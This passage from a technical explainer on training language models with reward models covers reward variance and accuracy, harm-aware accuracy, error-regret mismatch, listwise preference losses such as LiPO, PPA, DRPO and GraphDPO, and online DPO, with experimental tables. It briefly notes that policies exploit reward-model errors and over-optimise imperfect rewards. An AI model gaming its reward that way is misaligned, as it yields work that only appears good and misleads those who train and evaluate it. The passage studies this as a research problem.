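Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance but would not solve the problem, because developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, and scaling up the scores also scales up the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, scaling the scores did not change the trends.

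### Variance and accuracy in experiments

The researchers tested the theory with six reward models, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true judge. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. For the sixth, they divided ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved the order of the answers to each prompt but left little variance in the scores on that half. They then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

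True reward rose much more slowly with the sixth reward model than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even produced a better policy than training on ArmoRM's own scores. ArmoRM's scores had a variance of 0.26 on the policy's answers, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained reward models. The imperfect model's advantage was temporary, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could later fall.

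The table shows the correlation between several properties of the reward models and the gain in true reward after one epoch. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

| Starting policy and judge | Variance | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
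| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different judge | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Variance predicts best in the first row. In the other three, variance alone predicts only moderately well. In the last row even the combination predicts poorly, perhaps because the five trained reward models had similar variances in that row. Each correlation is based on six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate and slow. Including that model lowers the correlations for accuracy.

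The two accuracy columns differ because a reward model can rank answers from one source well and answers from another poorly. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers ordered 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by Pythia-2.8B. Reward models with this kind of gap were poor guides for training, and policies tended to exploit their errors.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

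Since reward variance is measured on the policy's own answers, the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that often generates the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often generates the second answer but almost never the first, so no single ranking of the two reward models could be right for both policies.

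*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also tested this with four public reward models and six starting policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs, at 86%, but produced the best policy in only one of the six cases. In that case, the starting policy was a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had trained on example answers. When the starting policy was Meta's own Instruct version of the same model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the worst policy of the four reward models.

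Variance alone didn't predict which reward model would produce the best policy either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers and never produced the best policy. Some differences between reward models were small. When the researchers switched from RLOO to another algorithm, GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the Llama model, and the differences among all four results there were within the noise.

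### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Several of the same researchers worked on *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes how an individual error in a reward model's scores changes what a policy learns. It starts from the same formula for the push on each answer.

Training makes the policy less likely to produce answers that score below the average. If a reward model gives a bad answer −0.9 instead of −0.5, or puts two such answers in the wrong order, the policy will generally still learn to produce them less often. Shang and colleagues call these errors benign. Scoring the best answer below the average is an exception, because it keeps the policy from learning that answer.

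Errors on answers that the policy hardly ever writes are also benign at first, because the low probability makes the push small. However, the theorem guarantees this only for very small probabilities. For a policy with one logit per answer and scoring errors of at most 1, the result changes by at most one percentage point up to training time $T$ if the misjudged answers have a total initial probability below $0.02\,e^{-10T}$, which is about one in a million for $T=1$ and 4 in 10¹¹ for $T=2$. A small push can still add up given enough training, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier example in which a policy learns to write a rare, overrated kind of answer.

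More surprisingly, an error can speed up learning. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, a policy initially writes the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and each of three bad ones 15% of the time. The table compares the initial pushes under the true scores with those under scores that wrongly treat the mediocre answer as bad.

| Answer | Probability | True score | Push | Altered score | Push |
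|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true scores, the mediocre answer gets eight times the upward push of the best one because it is ten times as common. Its probability grows so fast that the best answer's probability falls. Once the policy produces almost only the mediocre answer, its average score is close to 0.8. The best answer scores only 0.2 above that average, so learning almost stops. With the altered scores, only the best answer gets an upward push, so the policy moves directly towards it.

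The true scores lead to slower learning even though their reward variance at the start of training is higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.19 for the altered scores, so initial variance would not have predicted this result. The variance under the true scores collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If its initial probability is $p$, training on the true scores takes a time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the altered scores takes at most order $1/p$. The ratio between these bounds grows only tenfold each time $p$ falls by a factor of 10¹³, although the actual delay may be longer than the bounds guarantee. The result assumes that training on one answer has no direct effect on the others' logits. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it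 can help the policy find the best one, so marking it down may do harm.

By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. If a bad answer scores higher than the best one, training can lead the policy to write the bad answer, as in ordinary over-optimisation. If a bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer, the policy may spend a long time writing the bad answer before it learns to write the best one.

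An experiment by Shang and colleagues supports the idea that mediocre answers can stall learning. They gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formatting instructions, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only for following both taught it both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of instructions, giving half the reward for each worked well even though one was harder than the other.

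### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a measure that ignores errors likely to be benign. Under harm-aware accuracy, a misordered pair still counts as correct if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, so the condition for a correct pair becomes

$$r(x,y_l)\;<\;\max\big\{r(x,y_w),\,\bar r(x)\big\}$$

If an example has several rejected answers, the highest-scoring one must meet this condition. An evaluator estimates $\bar r(x)$ by sampling answers from the policy, ten per prompt in these experiments. The measure therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

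In the example with qualities of 10, 3, 2 and 1, harm-aware accuracy ranks the other scorer above Scorer A, which is the more useful order. The rejected answers in the other scorer's three misordered pairs score 0.05 or 0.10, below the policy's average of 0.145 under the spread scores, so all six pairs count as correct. Scorer A still has one error, because the answer it wrongly puts first must score above the average.

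To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM again as the true judge. They ran each combination three times and measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The table, calculated from their published results, gives the rank correlation of each measure with the gain in true reward. It also gives the loss from choosing the reward model with the highest value on that measure, as a share of the largest gain any of the 13 achieved.

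| Language model | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, choosing by accuracy | Loss, choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama models, where it identified the best reward model, but made little difference for the other two. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no instruction training, so its answers probably scored very low. Few rejected answers would then fall below their average, leaving almost no errors to ignore. Shang and colleagues report that all the correlations were below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so even the improvement for the Llama models is uncertain. But the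 researchers found similar trends with another set of prompts, another reward model as judge, and GPT models judging win rates.

Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy revealed how poorly the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward would work for training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The trained policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting point, according to a GPT-4 judge. Yet the reward model ordered 83% of the pairs correctly, the sixth-highest accuracy of the 13, and harm-aware accuracy for that combination was 85%, in the middle of the range. The same reward model produced the largest gain for OLMo and the smallest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13, at 78%, but the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct policy trained with it won 77% of comparisons with its starting point, more than any other.

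Shang and colleagues also tried weighting the pairs by how likely the policy was to write the answers. This didn't consistently help, which suggests that errors on unlikely answers were not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly. Measuring accuracy on *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

The theory covers only a single prompt, a simple policy without a neural network, and exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and updates for one prompt can affect the answers to others. A pair's label also doesn't show how good either answer is, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether a misjudged answer is mediocre or terrible.

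### Low average error without low regret

Measuring the average error between a reward model's scores and the true rewards, instead of counting misordered pairs, has a similar weakness. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the amount by which a policy's average true reward falls short of that of a better target policy. This problem is known as error-regret mismatch.

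Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how large the mismatch can be when a developer uses a reward model to select among a policy's answers. They measure the reward model's average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on answers from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and describe the target policy $\pi^*$ by its coverage coefficient:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

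If the target policy writes only the best one in 10,000 of the original policy's answers, in their original proportions, $C$ is 10,000. For any selection method, Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases in which

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.01, the lower bound on worst-case regret is 0.25 for $C=10{,}000$ but only 0.01 for $C=16$. Mistakes on rare answers barely affect the average error, even though the target policy needs those answers.

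Errors that average out to zero can also mislead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score equals the true quality when that quality is above 1 or below −1. For answers in between, the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from answers of middling quality that happened to receive a large positive error. As the score required for selection rises, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 0, the same as with no selection. Noise that is independent of quality, as in the simple model of the previous section, would not have this effect as long as extreme errors were very rare.

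*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes another way the same problem can arise. It splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the feature accompanies good answers in the preference data but not when the model is in use, the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it can lower the share of acceptable answers.

If the original policy already writes good answers reasonably often, $C$ is small, and a low average error is enough to guarantee a good result with a suitable selection method. Best-of-N achieves the best possible guarantee only if $N$ is well chosen and the target policy makes no single answer much more likely than the original policy does. Beyond some point, more candidates make the result worse. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then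 fell as $N$ grew. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise bounds the regret of best-of-N by the reward model's worst error, and finds that choosing among the candidates less strictly by score helps when the reward model is poor.

Another condition is a stricter penalty for moving away from the original policy. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so making an answer 10,000 times as likely adds only 9.2 nats. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it discourages the policy from relying on answers that were rare in the data. Huang and colleagues build this penalty into a selection method that achieves the best possible guarantee and doesn't get worse with more candidates.

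For policies trained offline, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that simply maximising a learned reward is safe only if the data cover every policy that training might produce, while a cautious method needs data that cover just one good policy. The paper concludes that covering one good policy is not enough for DPO with an added imitation loss. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a guarantee for an imitation loss under partial coverage, but defines coverage differently.

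Stopping early can also help. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before further optimisation of an imperfect reward lowers the true one. The results concern general reinforcement learning problems, so applying the rule to a language model would require a usable limit on how wrong its reward model can be.

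## Training on ranked lists instead of pairs

A pair loss cannot give extra weight to mistakes about the best answer, because a pair doesn't show where its two answers rank among the others. Search-engine researchers addressed this by training on ranked lists, and language-model developers can do the same. Annotators who have already read a prompt can rank several answers with little extra work, and a reward model can score as many answers as the policy generates.

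The ranking losses carry over with answers in place of documents. The score $s_i$ of an answer is usually its implicit reward.

### The Plackett-Luce loss

The paper that introduced DPO also derived a version for lists, but did not test it. It uses the Plackett-Luce model from search ranking. For $K$ answers, numbered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

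This is ListMLE with implicit rewards as scores, and DPO's incomputable factor $Z(x)$ cancels in every fraction. With two answers, only one term is left:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=-\log\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

This is the DPO loss. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO; Song et al., 2024) also uses the Plackett-Luce formula but scores the answers differently.

Developers can also use only part of the order. In *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) keep only the first $k$ terms of the sum. With $k=1$, the loss compares the best answer with all the others together, and with $k=K-1$ it covers the full order. They argue that users look mainly at the top few results and that feedback on the lower ones is unreliable. Their method uses the model's confidence to set $k$ for each query and starts training with small values of $k$.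 They tested it on recommendation and product search, where the model orders items from a given set, so their results don't show whether it improves free text.

### LiPO and the lambda weights

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) showed that many preference-training methods use the same losses as search ranking. DPO's loss is RankNet's loss on a list of two. A version of SLiC, an older method, uses the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j))$, which drops to zero once the better answer's score $s_i$ exceeds the worse answer's score $s_j$ by 1.

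They found two weaknesses in these methods. Pair losses don't use the rest of the list, and even the Plackett-Luce loss uses only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another. It treats three answers graded 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three graded 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

Their own method, LiPO-λ, uses the LambdaRank weights from search. Write $\psi_i$ for the grade of answer $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1$ for its gain, and $r_i$ for its current rank by the policy's scores. The loss is

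$$\sum_{i,j:\;\psi_i>\psi_j}|G_i-G_j|\;\left|\frac{1}{\ln(1+r_i)}-\frac{1}{\ln(1+r_j)}\right|\;\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

The last factor is the DPO loss on the pair, and the first two set its weight. The second factor is 1/ln 2 − 1/ln 3 = 0.53 for ranks 1 and 2, 1/ln 4 − 1/ln 5 = 0.10 for ranks 3 and 4, and 0.03 for ranks 7 and 8. If the gap in gains is the same, swapping the top two answers counts about five times as much as swapping the third and fourth.

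The first factor measures how strongly one answer is preferred to the other. The top two answers differ in gain by 0.57 in the first list of three above and by 0.01 in the second, so the pair counts almost 60 times as much in the first.

The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes the scores of four answers up or down when the scores are nearly equal but already in the right order. Each row is scaled so that the push on the best answer is 1. The last row assumes equally spaced gains.

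| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst only | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Plackett-Luce, full order | +1 | +0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two terms | +1 | +0.56 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| LiPO-λ | +1 | +0.05 | −0.35 | −0.71 |

The full Plackett-Luce loss pushes hardest on the worst answer, because that answer is in the denominator of every term. Training on a whole list therefore does not by itself put more emphasis on the top-ranked answers. The lambda weights do, but not at the first step, when the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the ranks in the formula are arbitrary.

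### How LiPO was tested

Liu and colleagues trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on forum-post summaries and helpful dialogue. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair of answers. Each answer's grade was its average chance of winning its comparisons.

DPO and SLiC trained on all the pairs from the same eight answers, with labels from the same reward model, so only the loss differed. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own answers, as judged by the language model PaLM 2. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point.

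| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet's softmax loss | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| SLiC, all pairs | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than DPO on all pairs, and the softmax loss did much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax loss suits lists where only a few items are relevant, such as search results with one click, whereas most sampled answers are plausible. LiPO-λ led by one to three points. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, it beat DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

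Human raters favoured LiPO-λ by a wider margin on summaries than on dialogue. When they compared three summaries, one from each model, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the Plackett-Luce model's 16%, and had no clear favourite in the rest. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%.

The lambda weights seem to matter, because replacing either factor with a constant lowered the win rate. LiPO-λ was the only method that kept improving as the lists grew longer.

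Liu and colleagues ran one test on rankings made by people, using 2,600 prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset with three ranked answers each. LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1%, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. With only 155 test prompts, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three answers. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, so the three answers always got grades of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, however close they were.

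### Losses that approximate NDCG

LiPO-λ still adds up pair losses. Zhao, Wang and Yin instead try to train directly on NDCG, which requires a smooth version of sorting. They describe their method, PPA, in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025), and first published it as OPO in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024).

PPA replaces the sorted list with a table of probabilities. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is roughly the chance that answer $j$ belongs at rank $i$. For $n$ answers, row $i$ is the softmax, over all answers $j$, of

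$$\frac{(n+1-2i)\,s_j-\sum_k|s_j-s_k|}{\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the sorting is. Suppose three answers have scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. With $\tau=1$, their shares of first place are 46%, 38% and 15%. With $\tau=0.1$, they are 88%, 12% and practically zero, which is close to true sorting. Rescaling then makes each answer's shares add up to one across the ranks. The loss is the negative NDCG of this soft ranking, with each rank's gain averaged over the answers that might hold that rank.

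A simpler alternative, ApproxNDCG, blurs the ranks themselves. An answer's rank is 1 plus the number of answers that score higher, and ApproxNDCG replaces each yes-or-no comparison in that count with a sigmoid:

$$\hat r_j=1+\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma\big(\alpha(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

With $\alpha=25$, the setting Zhao and colleagues used, two answers scored 0.10 and 0.05 get ranks of 1.22 and 1.78 instead of 1 and 2.

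They argue that NDCG suits lists better than DPO's loss does, because an average loss below 0.693, the threshold for ordering a single pair correctly, does not guarantee that a whole list is in the right order. That is true, but a low enough average does guarantee it. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so if the average loss is below 0.693/28, or about 0.025, every pair is in the right order.

They also argue that NDCG requires only that better answers score higher, whereas DPO keeps widening the margins. This is more accurate for true NDCG than for the smooth version. With $\tau=1$, the blurred list approaches the true one only when the gaps between scores are much larger than 1, so PPA's loss also rewards wider margins.

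In their experiments, by the time the losses levelled off, PPA had corrected more of the pairs that the reference model misordered by summed likelihood than DPO or LiPO-λ had. Which pairs it corrected still depended heavily on how the reference model had ranked them. PPA scores answers by implicit reward, so even a perfect NDCG would not guarantee the right order by likelihood.

When Zhao and colleagues lowered $\tau$ to approximate NDCG more closely, the win rate of the generated text tended to fall. One reason they give is that a close approximation, like NDCG itself, is flat almost everywhere and so provides little gradient for training. The other is that strict sorting forces a gap between good answers with nearly equal grades, which can make the model less likely to generate some of them. In search, too, the loss closest to the metric was not always the best one to train on.

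### Better losses or more answers?

A list of eight answers carries more information than a pair, so a list method can beat ordinary DPO even if its loss is no better. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues help separate the effect of the extra information from that of the loss. They combined four answers per prompt from UltraFeedback with five from a Llama-3-8B model, graded them with the reward model ArmoRM, and kept eight. They then trained two models with several losses and compared each trained model with its starting point on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

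| Loss | Answers used | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 58.0% | 74.8% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 8 | 58.7% | 86.7% |
| DPO, all pairs | 8 | 57.2% | 82.8% |
| SLiC, all pairs | 8 | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Plackett-Luce | 8 | 57.1% | 83.5% |
| LambdaRank weights, as in LiPO-λ | 8 | 58.7% | 86.1% |
| ApproxNDCG | 8 | 58.2% | 85.8% |
| PPA | 8 | 61.6% | 87.5% |

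For Mistral-7B, using all eight answers with DPO's ordinary pair loss raised the win rate by 12 points. Switching from that to PPA added less than one point, which is within the margin of error of about two points. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the worst of the eight answers is often trivially bad, so a model learns little from avoiding it. On the much smaller Qwen model, the extra answers made hardly any difference with DPO, and PPA led by about three points, which is roughly the margin of error for that model.

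Another of their tests supports this. When PPA's loss on the Qwen model counted only the top four ranks of each eight-answer list, the model did about as well as one trained on lists of four. They conclude that the number of answers matters more than how precisely the metric is calculated.

*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) reported larger gains for its method, DRPO, which sorts answers with a network of soft swaps. Each layer compares neighbouring answers and partly swaps them. The fraction swapped depends on the difference between their scores and is one half in a tie. Multiplying the layers together gives the same kind of probability table as in PPA, which DRPO uses to compute an approximate NDCG.

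Instead of the implicit reward, DRPO also uses a different score: the average log-likelihood per token, minus a running average for answers of the same correct rank, plus a bonus that grows towards the bottom of the list. Because of the bonus, a better answer has to lead a worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between them in the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen1.5 models on Anthropic's dialogue data, with eight answers per prompt scored by a public reward model. The table gives the models' win rates against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4.

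| Method | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| PRO | 28.4% | 37.6% |
| DPO's Plackett-Luce version | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

Again, more answers helped even with the pair loss. PRO did much worse than the Plackett-Luce version of DPO, so the choice of score can matter as much as the loss formula that uses it.

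That also makes DRPO's lead harder to interpret. With the ordinary implicit reward instead of the new score, DRPO's win rate on the smaller model was 38.3%, compared with 35.6% for LiPO-λ. The reported uncertainties are three to four points, so the two results are hard to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues gave the new score to PiRank, an older ranking method, its win rate rose from 26.1% to 42.4%, almost level with DRPO. They did not publish a test of LiPO-λ with the new score.

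The choice of discount for lower ranks mattered little. Zhou and colleagues tried four discounts, which made confusing ranks 1 and 2 count between about 4 and 15 times as much as confusing ranks 3 and 4, yet the win rates ranged only from 40.4% to 43.4%. When Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback's lists of four, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5% with DRPO, 25.3% with LiPO-λ and 15.1% with DPO.

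These 2024 results concern models that are now old. They suggest that most of the gain over ordinary DPO came from using more answers, and that giving more weight to the top of the ranking added a smaller, less certain gain.

### Ties and unreliable rankings

Newer work tests the list losses on newer models and addresses two of their weaknesses. The first is how they handle ties. If a grader only checks whether a solution is correct, eight solutions might include five right ones and three wrong ones. A strict ranking orders all 28 pairs, but only 5 × 3 = 15 of them contain one right and one wrong solution. The Plackett-Luce loss also trains on the order of the other 13, which is arbitrary.

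Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, replace the list with a graph in which an arrow runs from each answer to every answer that is strictly worse. Their method, GraphDPO, applies a Plackett-Luce term to each answer that has worse ones below it:

$$\ell_i=-s_i+\log\Big(e^{s_i}+\sum_{k\text{ worse than }i}e^{s_k}\Big)$$

Tied answers have no arrow between them and never compete. With two answers, the loss is again DPO's.

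The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B with eight fresh samples per prompt, whereas the earlier experiments used fixed answers. The table gives the models' scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). These scores measure whether the solutions the models write are correct, not how well they order pairs.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
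|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst of eight | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

In two of the three tests, a strict ranking of all eight answers was hardly better than a single pair. LiPO-λ beat DPO by almost three points in mathematics and by less than one in programming, but DPO was trained on only two of the eight answers, so the two methods did not have the same information. GraphDPO with two samples per prompt amounts to DPO. It reached 88.8% on GSM8K, more than DPO did with the best and worst of eight. With four samples it reached 92.0%, and further samples added little.

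*Beyond Pairs* attributes much of GraphDPO's lead to its treatment of ties. This is plausible for the lead over PRO, which differs from GraphDPO only in imposing a strict order, but less clear for the lead over LiPO-λ, whose formula also skips pairs with equal grades.

The second weakness is that the ranking itself may be wrong. Longer lists require finer distinctions, and a reward model that can tell good from bad may still confuse third place with fourth. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, mix the Plackett-Luce loss for the observed ranking $\sigma^\star$ with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

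$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^\star)+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma)$$

A larger constant $\rho$ means less trust in the labels. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's current order, so one sort is enough to find it.

With two answers, the extra term gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, which ordinary DPO lacks. Once the policy orders the pair as labelled, the second part of the loss grows with the margin, and the total is lowest at a margin of $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$. With $\rho=0.05$, this is 2.9, or 29 nats if $\beta=0.1$.

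Wu and colleagues first tested ranking alone, using UltraFeedback's lists of four answers. They measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With clean labels, Qwen3-8B reached 0.36 with the Plackett-Luce loss, 0.35 with the robust version and 0.32 with DPO. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to pair accuracies of 68%, 67% and 66%. When the researchers corrupted every training list by moving a worse answer to the top, tau fell to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.04. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO was slightly ahead with clean labels.

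Next, they trained policies on fresh samples that a reward model ranked, and GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's chosen answers.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, ordinary loss | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| Four answers, ordinary loss | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| Two answers, robust loss | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Four answers, robust loss | 10.5% | 28.9% |

The robust rows use the best of several values of $\rho$, 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger. Moving from pairs to lists of four made the text slightly worse with the ordinary loss and barely better with the robust one. Adding the robust term helped more than moving to lists, and it improved the results for pairs too. So more answers per prompt don't always help when the labels are noisy.

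### What lists repair and what they leave open

In the earlier example with four possible answers, DPO's loss on one pair was the same for a good policy and for one that wrote a worthless answer 95% of the time. With a ranked list of all four answers, the Plackett-Luce loss would have fallen from 3.18 to 3.06 for the good policy and risen from 3.18 to 3.89 for the bad one. Lists also rank the rejected answers against each other, so training can distinguish a mediocre answer from a terrible one.

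But the loss can be used to identify the bad policy only because the list includes the worthless answer. For a real prompt, a list of eight graded answers leaves out nearly all the possible answers, just as a pair does.

The scores are still relative, even in the losses that approximate NDCG. In PPA, adding a constant to every score shifts every entry in a row by the same amount, which leaves the softmax unchanged, and DRPO's soft swaps depend only on differences between scores. Zhou and colleagues' loss would not change if every answer on the list became less likely per token by the same factor, although they say that their score maximises the likelihood of preferred answers in absolute terms. The ECHO models collapsed under a Plackett-Luce loss, which has the same property.

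Lists fixed in advance also go out of date. The eight answers in LiPO's experiments came from the starting model, and as the policy changes, it begins to write answers that nobody has graded. Liu and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest drawing the lists from the policy during training.

NDCG on given answers is also not a much better measure of progress than pair accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared both with the win rate according to a reward model during DRPO training. The correlation with win rate was 0.952 for NDCG and 0.949 for pair accuracy on the smaller Qwen1.5 model, and 0.84 and 0.81 on the larger one. The published significance levels imply only eight checkpoints per model, and measures that all rise during a run will correlate anyway. NDCG and pair accuracy correlated with each other at 0.97 or higher, so they were nearly the same measure on these lists.

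In the robust training runs, closer agreement with the reward model's rankings did not always mean better generated text. Among the Qwen3-8B policies, the one trained on four answers with $\rho=0.10$ agreed best with those rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.27 and the right answer in first place 44% of the time. With $\rho=0.05$, these figures were lower, at 0.24 and 41%, but GPT-4 preferred the policy's text to the dataset's chosen answer in 28.9% of comparisons, compared with 25.8% for $\rho=0.10$.

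## Training on the model's own fresh outputs

A fixed list of graded answers goes out of date once the policy begins to write something else. On-policy training collects new answers throughout. In its simplest form, online DPO, each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge, usually a reward model or another language model, picks the better one.
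3. The developer updates the policy with the DPO loss on these new pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

In iterative DPO, developers generate a large batch of outputs and train on all of it before sampling again. RLHF with PPO follows the same loop but uses scores instead of preference pairs.

### Why fresh samples bring training closer to win rate

In the earlier example with four possible answers, a policy had a low DPO loss on one pair but wrote a worthless answer 95% of the time. If this policy sampled two answers, about one pair in ten would contain the worthless answer and a better one. The judge would prefer the better one, and the update would make the worthless answer less likely. In nearly all the other pairs, both answers would be the worthless one, so the judge would have nothing to compare. With eight samples, the chance of a useful comparison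 rises to about one in three.

Fresh sampling also weights answers by how often the policy writes them, which is one of the two conditions in Zhang and Ranganath's proof about win rate. They go on to ask which training objectives correspond to win rate, and define two properties. An objective has win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. It has win-rate consistency if its optimum achieves the highest possible win rate. Objectives of the following form have both, for any increasing function $h$, if one applies the same $h$ when measuring the win rate:

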